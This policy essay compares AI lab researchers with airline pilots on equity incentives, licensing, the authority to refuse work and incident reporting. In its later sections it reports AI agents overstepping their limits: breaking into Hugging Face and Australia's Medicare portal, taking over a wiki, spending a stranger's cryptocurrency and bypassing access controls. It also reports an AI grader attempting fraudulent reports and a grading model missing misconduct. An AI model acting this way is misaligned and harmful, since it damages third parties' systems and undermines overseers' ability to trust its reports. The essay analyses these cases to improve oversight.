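Very few people care only about themselves, and a researcher who gives even a little weight to strangers will get a very different result. If the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, cutting its probability by 1 in 10 million prevents 800 deaths on average. A researcher who gives up $1 million to do this pays $1,250 per life, less than most estimates of what the best health charities spend to save a life. If the thousand researchers act together, they pay $12.50 per life.

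On these numbers, a completely selfish researcher would almost never refuse. But even a slight concern for others would outweigh the researcher's equity and lead them to refuse almost every time, as long as they believe the risk estimate.

It is much harder for a researcher than for a pilot to believe that refusing a task would prevent harm. A captain can see ice on a wing, but no test can show a researcher that refusing would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million. Some researchers think it would raise the chance, because they believe their own lab is more careful than its competitors and that if it slows down, a less careful one will build the most powerful systems first. Others expect AI to cure diseases and count the people who would die waiting for those cures. A researcher who holds either view and cares deeply about strangers may conclude that they should work faster.

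Pilots rarely face this problem. When a captain refuses to take off in a damaged aircraft, its passengers are safer whatever other airlines do.

Money may therefore matter mainly by influencing what people believe. A researcher with $10 million in company stock has a financial reason to find the argument about careless competitors convincing. The argument could still be correct, and people without shares also make it. But colleagues with large holdings are poor judges of it because they have a financial stake in the answer, as airlines do when judging how much rest pilots need.

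### Pilots have money at stake too

Pilots can also lose a great deal of money, so contrasting brave pilots with well-paid researchers is too simple. At large American airlines, a pilot's hiring date determines which aircraft they fly, which routes and days off they get, and much of their pay. This seniority doesn't transfer between airlines, so a captain with twenty years' service who moves to a competitor normally starts at the bottom of its seniority list and could lose more than half their salary. This ties pilots to one employer at least as firmly as unvested shares tie an engineer, and it gives them a strong interest in keeping that employer in business.

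Pilots can nevertheless refuse flights, largely because their union defends them and they keep their seniority after a justified refusal. The researcher in the example gives up $1 million by refusing, because they have to leave the lab to do so.

Sharing the danger also doesn't make pilots cautious about everything. ALPA left long commutes out of its submission on the Colgan crash, although fatigue from commuting put pilots' own lives at risk. Many pilots want to live far from their base, and ALPA had to answer to them as well as to passengers.

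#### United's employee-owners

United Airlines once tried an ownership structure close to that of an AI lab. In 1994 its employees took 55% of the company in exchange for cuts in pay and benefits worth nearly $5 billion over about six years. The pilots and machinists took part through their unions, each of which also gained a board seat, but the flight attendants did not take part.

United's years of employee ownership are an obvious place to check whether owning shares makes staff careless about safety, but the accident record can't settle the matter. United had fatal crashes in 1989 and 1991, both after mechanical failures, and then none between the 1994 buyout and its bankruptcy in December 2002, apart from the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Fatal crashes at a single airline are so rare that this improvement may be luck, and American airlines were generally becoming safer at the time.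 A better test would compare how often United's pilots refused flights or reported hazards before and after the buyout.

In the summer of 2000, United's pilots refused to work overtime during contract negotiations, and the airline cancelled thousands of flights. This hurt the company, and employees owned most of it. Ownership hadn't made the pilots behave like other shareholders, perhaps because each of them gained more from a pay rise than they lost from a lower share price. United's later bankruptcy made the shares almost worthless, so employees who had given up wages for stock lost the value of the stock as well.

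The United pilots held their shares through a collective arrangement that came with board seats. Anthropic's staff have a weaker version of this. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a special class of employee stock that carries votes only on certain limited matters and no right to profits. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff who wanted more caution could refuse to vote for overruling it, but staff who were worried about their shares could vote in favor.

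### What staff say about the risk

AI researchers would have little personal reason to act if they thought catastrophe was very unlikely. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, some gave high estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compares these statements with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%.

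These estimates make the selfish case for collective action less weak. At $14 million per life, eliminating a 10% risk of death is worth $1.4 million to the person who faces it. A researcher who accepted Hubinger's lower bound and stood to lose $1 million in unvested equity would need collective action to remove about 70% of the risk to break even. Someone who put the risk at 5% would lose more than they gained even if collective action eliminated the risk.

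Hubinger and Marks are two safety researchers at one company, so their statements can't show what a typical engineer thinks. Senior people usually hold the most equity, so if Marks's remark about seniority is right, large holdings don't stop people from seeing the danger or saying so in public. Curi also found that some of the industry's most highly paid researchers are outspoken and have repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies. A person who has already sold $30 million of shares has the money to risk an argument with an employer. The staff most cautious about speaking out may be those who joined recently with a large grant and have sold nothing.

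People who worry about the technology also keep building it. Marks attributed this to commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. A critic could attribute it to the shares they hold, and either motive would lead to much the same behaviour. This makes the November 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI hard to interpret, because Sam Altman's return as chief executive also put an employee share sale at an $86 billion valuation back on track, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

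Anthropic's limits on share sales could provide some evidence of whether fear for the share price keeps staff quiet. If it does, more of them should speak out or resign after they can sell the next 35% of their stock. The evidence would be imperfect, because people who suddenly have $20 million also leave to retire, start companies or look after their children.

### Making refusal cheaper

Since lab staff can't be made to share more of the danger, the practical remedies reduce what they lose by refusing.

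Donation pledges are the least promising. Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity, which could come to more than $100 billion, according to Fore. The pledges limit what the founders can spend on themselves, but a donor who wants to fund good causes still wants the shares to rise, perhaps more so if the causes include AI safety. A donor who instead gives shares now to a charity that promptly sells them no longer gains from a later rise, but employees can't yet give away unvested shares, which do most to keep them from leaving.

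Some companies try to hire people who care less about money. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Candidates can guess which answer the company wants, and even those who answer sincerely may come to care more about money after several years of rising share prices.

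Paying cash instead of shares would work better. Staff who received their whole pay as monthly salary would have no reason to protect the share price and would forfeit nothing by leaving. A cash bonus due in three years would also give them no reason to protect the share price, but they would forfeit it if they left early. Matching the value of the shares in cash would be difficult, though. At the listing price, Anthropic's staff equity was worth far more than the $141 billion that the company had raised from investors, by Mowshowitz's count. The company could have offered a smaller sum in cash when it granted the shares, because they were worth much less then, but many recruits would have preferred a competitor that still paid in shares. A union could at least negotiate a choice between cash and shares.

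The most direct remedy is to protect vesting during a dispute. A contract could provide that equity keeps vesting while an employee refuses a task on safety grounds, and that an employee dismissed for refusing keeps the whole grant if an independent arbitrator finds the refusal reasonable. On a $2 million grant over four years, each quarter of continued vesting is worth $125,000. The same protection could cover a strike, and a union could build a fund to replace lost salary.

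If such a clause left each researcher in the stylised example with a 10% chance of losing the $1 million, the expected cost of refusing would fall to $100,000. A thousand researchers who together cut the risk by one percentage point would then each have a net gain of $40,000, even counting only the benefit to themselves. With complete protection, even a researcher acting alone would gain $1.40 and be in the same position as the pilot.

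A lab would worry that staff might invent safety objections to collect their shares without working. The contract could limit this risk by capping how long protected vesting lasts and requiring a written reason from the employee and a quick decision from the arbitrator. The arbitrator would still need some standard for a reasonable refusal. The contract would also have to back an AI researcher's judgement about when to refuse, as the law does for an airline captain.

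## Licences and the authority to refuse

Under American law, only a person with an individual licence can have a captain's authority over a flight. The licence belongs to that person, and the state, not the employer, issues it and can revoke it. AI researchers have neither a licence of this kind nor comparable authority, and licensing them would not automatically give them that authority.

### What an airline pilot's licence requires

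The highest American pilot's licence is the airline transport pilot certificate. According to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a guide to the regulations, applicants must normally be at least 23 and have flown 1,500 hours, including 500 hours of cross-country flying, 100 at night, 75 on instruments and 250 in command. They must already hold a commercial licence and an instrument rating, which permits flying in cloud. They must also complete a training course and pass a written test and a flight test. An airline captain also needs a first-class medical certificate, as Angle of Attack notes, and a type rating, a separate qualification for each model of large aircraft.

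First officers, who fly as second in command, could once work for airlines with a lesser licence. Congress ordered a change after the Colgan crash, and the FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) now requires them to hold both the airline certificate and a type rating. Some, such as former military pilots, can qualify with fewer flight hours.

The 1,500-hour requirement is a crude measure of competence. Both Colgan pilots had flown more than that, so the rule wouldn't have stopped either from flying. The licence may do more for safety by making pilots answerable to the state. The FAA can suspend or revoke the licence of a captain who knowingly takes off in an unsafe aircraft, even if the airline ordered the flight. A captain can therefore refuse on the grounds that the flight would put their licence at risk. The airline can only turn to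 another qualified pilot, who has the same reason to refuse. A dismissed captain keeps the licence and can still fly for another employer.

### From the refusal to the protection

An airline flight can't leave until the captain and a dispatcher, a licensed employee on the ground who plans the flight, have both signed a release. They may sign only if both believe the flight will be safe, according to *Responsibility for dispatch release* in the eCFR, an online edition of the federal regulations. A captain who doubts that an engine is sound can therefore stop the flight by refusing to sign, and so can the dispatcher. A broader rule, the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the captain directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation.

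Refusing to fly is often a duty as well as a right. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles retaliation complaints, explains this in a staff manual, the *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act*. A captain must not fly an aircraft that isn't airworthy, or fly when illness or fatigue makes the crew unfit. The captain writes any suspected fault in the aircraft's log, and the airline has to deal with the entry before the aircraft flies again. The airline can call another crew, but they will read the same log and have the same duty.

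In June 2011 a US Airways captain refused to fly an Airbus A330 from Philadelphia to Rome because of failures in two sources of electrical power. Security staff escorted the captain out of the airport. A second crew also refused, and the airline repaired the aircraft before a third crew flew it to Rome, six or seven hours late. The pilots' union counted six refusals and accused the airline of intimidation in a full-page newspaper advertisement, according to Phoenix New Times' *US Airways Pilots*. The captain's refusal stood even though the FAA manager responsible for the airline was less worried about the fault. The manager's view was that aircraft often fly safely without the backup power unit and that the captain had simply used the authority to decline an aircraft.

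If the airline punishes a captain for refusing, the captain can rely on a law called AIR21, which protects employees who refuse work they reasonably believe would break aviation safety rules, even if they turn out to be wrong. The captain has 90 days to complain to OSHA. If the refusal contributed to the punishment, the airline loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the captain anyway. OSHA can order back pay, damages and reinstatement, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the reinstatement.

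The captain's legal authority strengthens this protection. Don Douglas, a SkyWest captain, told the airline that the crew would be too tired for a 4 a.m. flight. SkyWest argued that the law didn't cover a prediction of fatigue. A judge disagreed because the regulations give the captain final authority, and a review board upheld the decision, according to The Employment Law Group's *ARB Rules that Pilot Engaged in Protected Conduct*.

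The penalties can be large, but they don't always deter retaliation. In December 2024 the Department of Labor (2024) ordered Asia Pacific Airlines, a cargo carrier in Guam, to pay more than $2 million to a pilot who was fired after refusing to fly with a suspect engine. The FAA had found that the pilot was right about the mechanics' faulty procedure. The award, which the airline could still appeal, included eight years of future salary. A judge had already ruled against the airline in 2019 for firing a pilot who raised safety concerns. Passenger airlines have lost similar cases. In 2012 the department ordered AirTran to reinstate a pilot it had fired after reports of mechanical problems, and to pay more than $1 million.

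A union can defend these refusals, but it can't freely organise them to win a pay dispute. In September 2011, three months after the Philadelphia incident, a federal judge barred the same US Airways union from disrupting flights through an illegal job action, according to Compass Lexecon's *US Airways v. USAPA* (2011). The airline had hired Compass Lexecon, an economics consultancy, to analyse the delays and cancellations, and the judge cited its analysis often. A captain using their authority to judge whether a particular flight is safe is different from pilots coordinating a slowdown.

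### The AI researcher's position

An AI evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe has no equivalent of a pilot's right to refuse to sign the dispatch release. American law gives no member of a lab's technical staff the final say over a training run or a model's launch. The lab can reassign the evaluator and give the work to a colleague, who has no licence to lose and may never learn why the evaluator refused.

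A right to refuse would solve only part of this problem. Under the conscience clause that DeepMind's organisers want, a project could continue without the staff who refused to work on it. A captain's refusal, by contrast, keeps the aircraft on the ground at least until another qualified crew has judged it safe.

A copy of AIR21 for AI would also protect less than the original, because pilots can cite detailed rules that a flight would break. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee could object that a release would breach the framework. But the company writes the framework and can revise it. California is still working out how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere.

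### The attempt to license software engineers

Software engineers have had a similar debate. In the late 1990s the Texas engineering board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help design a licensing exam for software engineers. ACM's council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and wouldn't solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from the two societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing.

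One of the council's reasons was practical, since a software engineer could get a licence only by qualifying as a Professional Engineer, and the exams for that title covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics (ACM, 2002). The other reason bears more directly on AI. The public would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could build reliable software, and the council thought the field knew too little to give that assurance. It worried that helping with the exam would "lull people into thinking we do know how to assure the public safety", according to the Communications of the ACM. Cem Kaner, a software engineering professor and lawyer who served on one of ACM's study panels, wrote in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* that licensing would probably do the profession serious harm.

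The exam went ahead without ACM, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered it in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and 19 registered for the sitting in April 2018. In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (2018). NCEES dropped the exam after 2019. Its director of exam services, Tim Miller, said that few software graduates were taking the preliminary exam, and that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the profession.

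This suggests that AI researchers wouldn't seek a licence voluntarily. It doesn't show whether a compulsory licence would have improved software, because hardly anyone needed the licence to work. An optional licence wouldn't help someone who wants to refuse, since the employer can give the job to an unlicensed person.

### Licences for people, companies and models

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest case for licensing AI engineers as individuals. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), a short version of that case, describes a licence as protection from managers who want to build faster than professional standards allow. Engineers would formally sign off on a finished product, as senior lawyers and doctors do, and a company that forced them to ignore the standards would risk being liable itself. A witness mentioned the proposal at a Senate subcommittee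 hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

The longer version, by Sharma (2025), would create a federal board of engineers and members of the public. The board would set standards, examine applicants and discipline engineers, including by revoking their licences. It would also decide which jobs required a licence. Training a model would certainly require one, but Sharma leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model would. Research would be exempt, on the grounds that a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. This could leave a large gap at a frontier lab, because the company could classify all internal use of a model as research.

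Most other proposals would license or inspect companies. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley suggested requiring companies to hold a licence to work on models like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). The campaign group ControlAI proposes a licence for any training run that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have the government define hazard levels and put independent examiners inside the companies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also want limits on development that outsiders can verify and audit.

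A company licence lets the regulator stop a training run, but it gives the company's staff no new authority. They could tell the regulator that the company was breaking the licence's terms, and the regulator would then decide what to do. Critics expect such licences to protect big companies from competition. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls them a means of "incumbent enrichment". Sharma thinks personal licences would have the opposite effect, because engineers could take them to a new company and use them to reassure investors. This seems less likely at the frontier, where a new company also needs enormous computing power.

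*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends formal accreditation for the outside auditors who check the labs, and legal safe harbours for those who follow good practice, since an audit firm could face liability far larger than its fees. In medicine, some researchers want to license the AI itself. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes their plan for a digital licensing board that would supervise clinical AI systems much as existing boards supervise doctors and nurses.

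### Nuclear reactor operators

Reactor operators may be a better model for AI staff than pilots because, like AI staff, they work in teams at a large installation where a mistake could harm people far away. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* sets out the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Anyone who handles a reactor's controls needs a personal licence, apart from trainees and some people who load fuel under supervision. Applicants take a written exam, an operating test and a medical examination. Licensed operators repeat the medical every two years and the operating test every year, and must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. The NRC can revoke a licence for false statements, broken rules or dangerous conduct.

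An operator is much less independent of the employer than a pilot is. The plant has to request the exam and certify that it needs the person. The licence covers only that plant and expires after six years, or as soon as the operator stops working there, so dismissal ends the licence too. The plant must notify the NRC within 30 days, according to CustomsMobile's *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status*, which at least gives the regulator a chance to ask why.

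The rules also do not give operators a captain's final authority. In an emergency, a plant may depart from the terms of its licence to protect the public if at least a senior operator approves. Someone higher in the company may make the decision instead, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*.

Like the operators' licence, a licence for AI staff might have to be specific to one workplace, since labs use different internal tools and an evaluator at one may need months to learn another's. But if it also expired on dismissal, it would give a researcher little protection. A better version would have a general part that the researcher kept after dismissal, like a pilot's certificate, and a part specific to the lab, like a type rating.

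### One signature before a training run or release

A law could require two signatures before a lab trained or released a model above a certain size, as airlines need two before a flight. The project head would sign, and so would a licensed evaluator who didn't report to that person. If the evaluator refused to sign, the reasons would go into a record that the regulator and any later signatory could read.

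Without such a record, the lab could look for someone willing to sign. Suppose it employs ten licensed evaluators, and each has an even chance of approving a doubtful model. If the lab may ask them in turn until one signs, the chance that all ten refuse is 1 in 1,024, so the model will almost certainly be released. If the first refusal holds until the regulator has reviewed it, the chance of immediate approval is one half. Real evaluators wouldn't decide independently, and a written refusal would make the next evaluator more careful, as the aircraft's log does for a second crew.

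The signature would mean more before a release than before a training run. Unlike a captain, who inspects an existing aircraft, an evaluator who signs before training has no model to test. The evaluator could still check the lab's security, its plan for monitoring the run and the results from smaller models. A further signature could come before the lab used the finished model to build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds a compulsory evaluation at this point more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model was safe enough.

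An evaluator would also face more pressure than a captain. One cancellation matters little to a large airline that operates thousands of flights a day, but a lab releases only a few major models a year. One person's refusal could delay much of the company's annual plan and lower the value of every colleague's shares. Few people would want to do that job alone. A small panel of licensed evaluators could share it, and the regulator could be given a deadline to settle disputes.

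### Objections to licensing AI staff

ACM's argument about false assurance applies at least as strongly to frontier AI, since no exam can show that someone knows how to make a powerful model safe. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that professions usually start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. That is a good reason to set minimum standards, but they would support only some refusals. An evaluator could refuse to sign if the lab had skipped a required test, but couldn't refuse because a test seemed too short unless the law protected the evaluator's professional judgement as broadly as it protects a captain's.

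Licensing can also keep competitors out. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma concedes that some of the rules are absurd. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. A licence would make AI researchers even scarcer, so a union might support it partly to raise pay. Sharma would put members of the public on the licensing board and let competition authorities police it. Licensing only the few people who sign for training runs and releases would limit the damage further, because everyone else could still enter the field without a licence.

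The speed of change is a harder problem. Sharma expects a board of experts to revise its standards faster than a legislature could, which is plausible. But Sharma's example of a good professional standard, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, took thousands of experts six years to write. AI may also do much of the work that a licensed person signs for. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that existing licences have no way of describing what the holder vouches for in that case. It suggests licensing people for particular AI-assisted tasks, or making them strictly liable for whatever they sign. Strict liability would make evaluators careful, but few would accept it unless their employer paid for insurance.

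Finally, no single person makes a frontier model, so requiring one person's signature might only determine who gets blamed. Sharma answers that malpractice law already divides responsibility among members of a hospital team. Airline captains also depend on other people's work, but the mechanics who approve repairs and the dispatchers who plan flights are licensed too. An AI evaluator would depend on unlicensed colleagues, some of whom might not want to pass on a bad result. The evaluator would therefore need direct access to the test records, and those colleagues would need a safe way to report anything missing from the records.

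## How failures come to light and who investigates them

Aviation staff in the United States can safely report problems to NASA, which collects reports in confidence, or, at many airlines, through a system the airline runs jointly with its unions and the FAA. Pilots' unions play a different role in each system, and another in the NTSB's crash investigations.

### The NTSB and its parties

In 1974 Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The board can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. It makes recommendations, and the department has 90 days to reply.

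An airline must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of some serious incidents that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. It must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records. Investigators usually publish the basic facts within about a month and a final report after one or two years.

The NTSB has about 400 employees, so it relies on the parties to an investigation for much of the technical knowledge. The FAA takes part by law, and the board picks the other parties, typically the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. They may send engineers and pilots but not lawyers or insurers. The NTSB's own staff write the analysis, and the board members vote on the probable cause.

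Parties to an NTSB investigation must leave public comment on it to the board. In 2014 the NTSB expelled both UPS and its pilots' union from the investigation of a fatal cargo plane crash in Birmingham, Alabama, because each had commented publicly.

Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. RAND, a research institute that studied the NTSB around 2000, warned that the threat of lawsuits gives parties a reason to steer an investigation. A union has a stake in the outcome too, since it wants to protect its members' reputations, as ALPA did after the Colgan crash. But when the airline and the union both take part, each can challenge the other's version of events.

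### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA then invited pilots to report their errors without penalty. Many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts read each report and may phone the person who sent it. They then detach the part of the form with the name on it and return it as a receipt. NASA sends out alerts about urgent hazards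 and publishes many of the anonymous reports in a database anyone can search.

Pilots keep the receipt for their report because it can save their licence. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days and the FAA learns of it some other way, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. The scheme doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents.

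ASRS receives about 100,000 reports in a normal year and has collected more than two million since it began. These totals can't measure how dangerous flying is, because people choose whether to report and some do it mainly for the receipt. The reports are more useful for finding hazards, such as a confusing chart that has misled crews from several airlines. Pilots' unions don't handle the reports, but they urge members to file them.

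### Joint review by the airline, the union and the FAA

NASA removes the names from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so an airline that reads one can't question the crew or retrain them. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) allows both, because pilots report to a committee at their own airline, with one member from the company, one from the FAA and usually one from the union. If a crew reports climbing above its assigned altitude, for example, the committee might arrange extra training for the pilots, ask the airline to rewrite a checklist, or close the case.

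The FAA won't penalise a pilot whose report the committee accepts, and a written agreement limits what the airline may do with it. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsehood or intentional disregard for safety. Most of the remaining reports describe events that the FAA would otherwise never have heard of, so the agency loses little by agreeing not to punish the pilots. Airlines pass many of these reports to NASA, where they make up a large part of the ASRS total.

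Pilots' unions have more influence in ASAP than in the NASA scheme, because they negotiate the protections and help to decide each case. They can also let the program lapse. ASAP began as a trial at American Airlines in 1994. The pilots' program there stopped in October 2008, cutting off a source of safety information, after the company and the union failed to agree on how far it should protect pilots from company discipline.

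### What counts as a crash in AI

Some AI failures come to light because the victim notices them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know its agents had done this until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). An airline would learn of a crash involving one of its aircraft much sooner.

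Other failures are known only inside the lab, just as United's pilots heard about the near miss and TWA's didn't. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks, but that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published its story. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on the abandoned site. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

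Existing catalogues of AI failures don't capture near misses well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors news stories and separates incidents, where an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) classes a precautionary limit on new OpenAI models as a hazard because no harm had occurred. But because the monitor depends on news stories, it can't include a near miss that no journalist has heard about.

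Diffuse harm is even harder to detect, because the lab itself may not know about it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. Texas has also sued, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and broke consumer-protection and child-safety laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

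Suppose 50 million Americans use a chatbot, and a change in its design raises their risk of suicide by 1%. At the national rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 7,000 of these users would die by suicide each year without the change, and the change would add 70 deaths. The yearly total typically varies by about 80 in either direction by chance, so nobody could see the effect in the death statistics. A family might find a disturbing conversation on a phone, but nobody could tell from one conversation that the design change caused more deaths overall.

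Finding this kind of harm is more like monitoring a drug's side effects than investigating a crash. Someone has to collect many cases and compare users with similar people who don't use the product. The company has the conversation logs, and its engineers know when the design changed. Those engineers could tell outsiders where to look, even if none of them could identify a particular victim.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

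At around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government website and turned to another. This was Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent broke into it and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the case from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI admitted that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

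Everyone at an airline soon knows about a crash. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a search through billions of old training and test runs. Like an airline with flight recorders, the company had records of what its agents had done, but apparently nobody had looked at the relevant ones before the search.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. An airline in that position would have had to call the NTSB immediately. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" that had let the model read program files and settings and write a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

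The Australian government was also slow to respond. Staff at Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. By contrast, when an airline calls the NTSB, a duty officer takes the call and can send a team the same day.

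Air crash investigators take control of the wreckage and the recorders. In the Medicare breach, Australia had the records on its own servers, but OpenAI held the agent's logs and offered to supply "supporting evidence". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, was still investigating when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. More than three months had passed since the breach. In a crash investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would normally have published its preliminary findings two months earlier.

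OpenAI apologised on 28 September, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it conceded that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology in person on 6 October at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

Albanese's department led the official review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose slow handling of the email also needed review. In an NTSB investigation, the airline can supply facts and argue its case, but it does not help decide the conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that on 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld its findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The NTSB puts interviews and data in a public file so that other airlines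 can learn from the accident.

Comparing this case to a plane crash may be too harsh, because Albanese called the direct effects minor and the NTSB spends far less effort on incidents that hurt nobody. Secrecy is also easier to justify in computer security, where a full account could help the next attacker. But neither of these reasons explains why OpenAI waited 29 days to warn a portal's owner about an open flaw.

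A protected reporting scheme for staff could have shortened those 29 days, because some employees knew about the breach and Australia didn't. It wouldn't have helped during the previous 54 days, when apparently no one at the lab knew there was anything to report. The lab needed better monitoring of its agents to detect the breach sooner.

### OpenAI's published cases

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving on a page it set up after the Hugging Face break-in. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest cases all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

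In one case, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after finding publicly available access details. In one of the two cases that OpenAI rated "critical", an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but a second AI model that graded its work didn't consistently treat the behavior as a problem. The most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, involved an automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. A lab that uses AI models to watch other models may therefore miss failures that a human reader would catch.

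Publication lets other labs check whether their own agents do the same things, which TWA could not do with United's warning. But OpenAI's framework for choosing and describing these cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases to publish and how serious they are. The company has complained that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for such reports, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

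ASRS receives 19 reports in less than two hours, on average. The ASRS and OpenAI totals measure different things, since a pilot can report a trivial slip in a few minutes and OpenAI investigates each case before publishing it. But aviation finds patterns because so many people send in small reports, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many small events occurred besides the 19 cases it published. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company also began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The process would resemble ASAP more closely if a staff representative and a regulator helped to review the reports.

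### Reporting and whistleblower law

Several laws now require labs to report serious incidents or protect employees who do.

| Law | What the lab must report, and when | Who receives the report | Which staff have protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents: 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, a suitable public authority | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents |
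| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents: 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | None under the act itself; the state's general whistleblower law applies |
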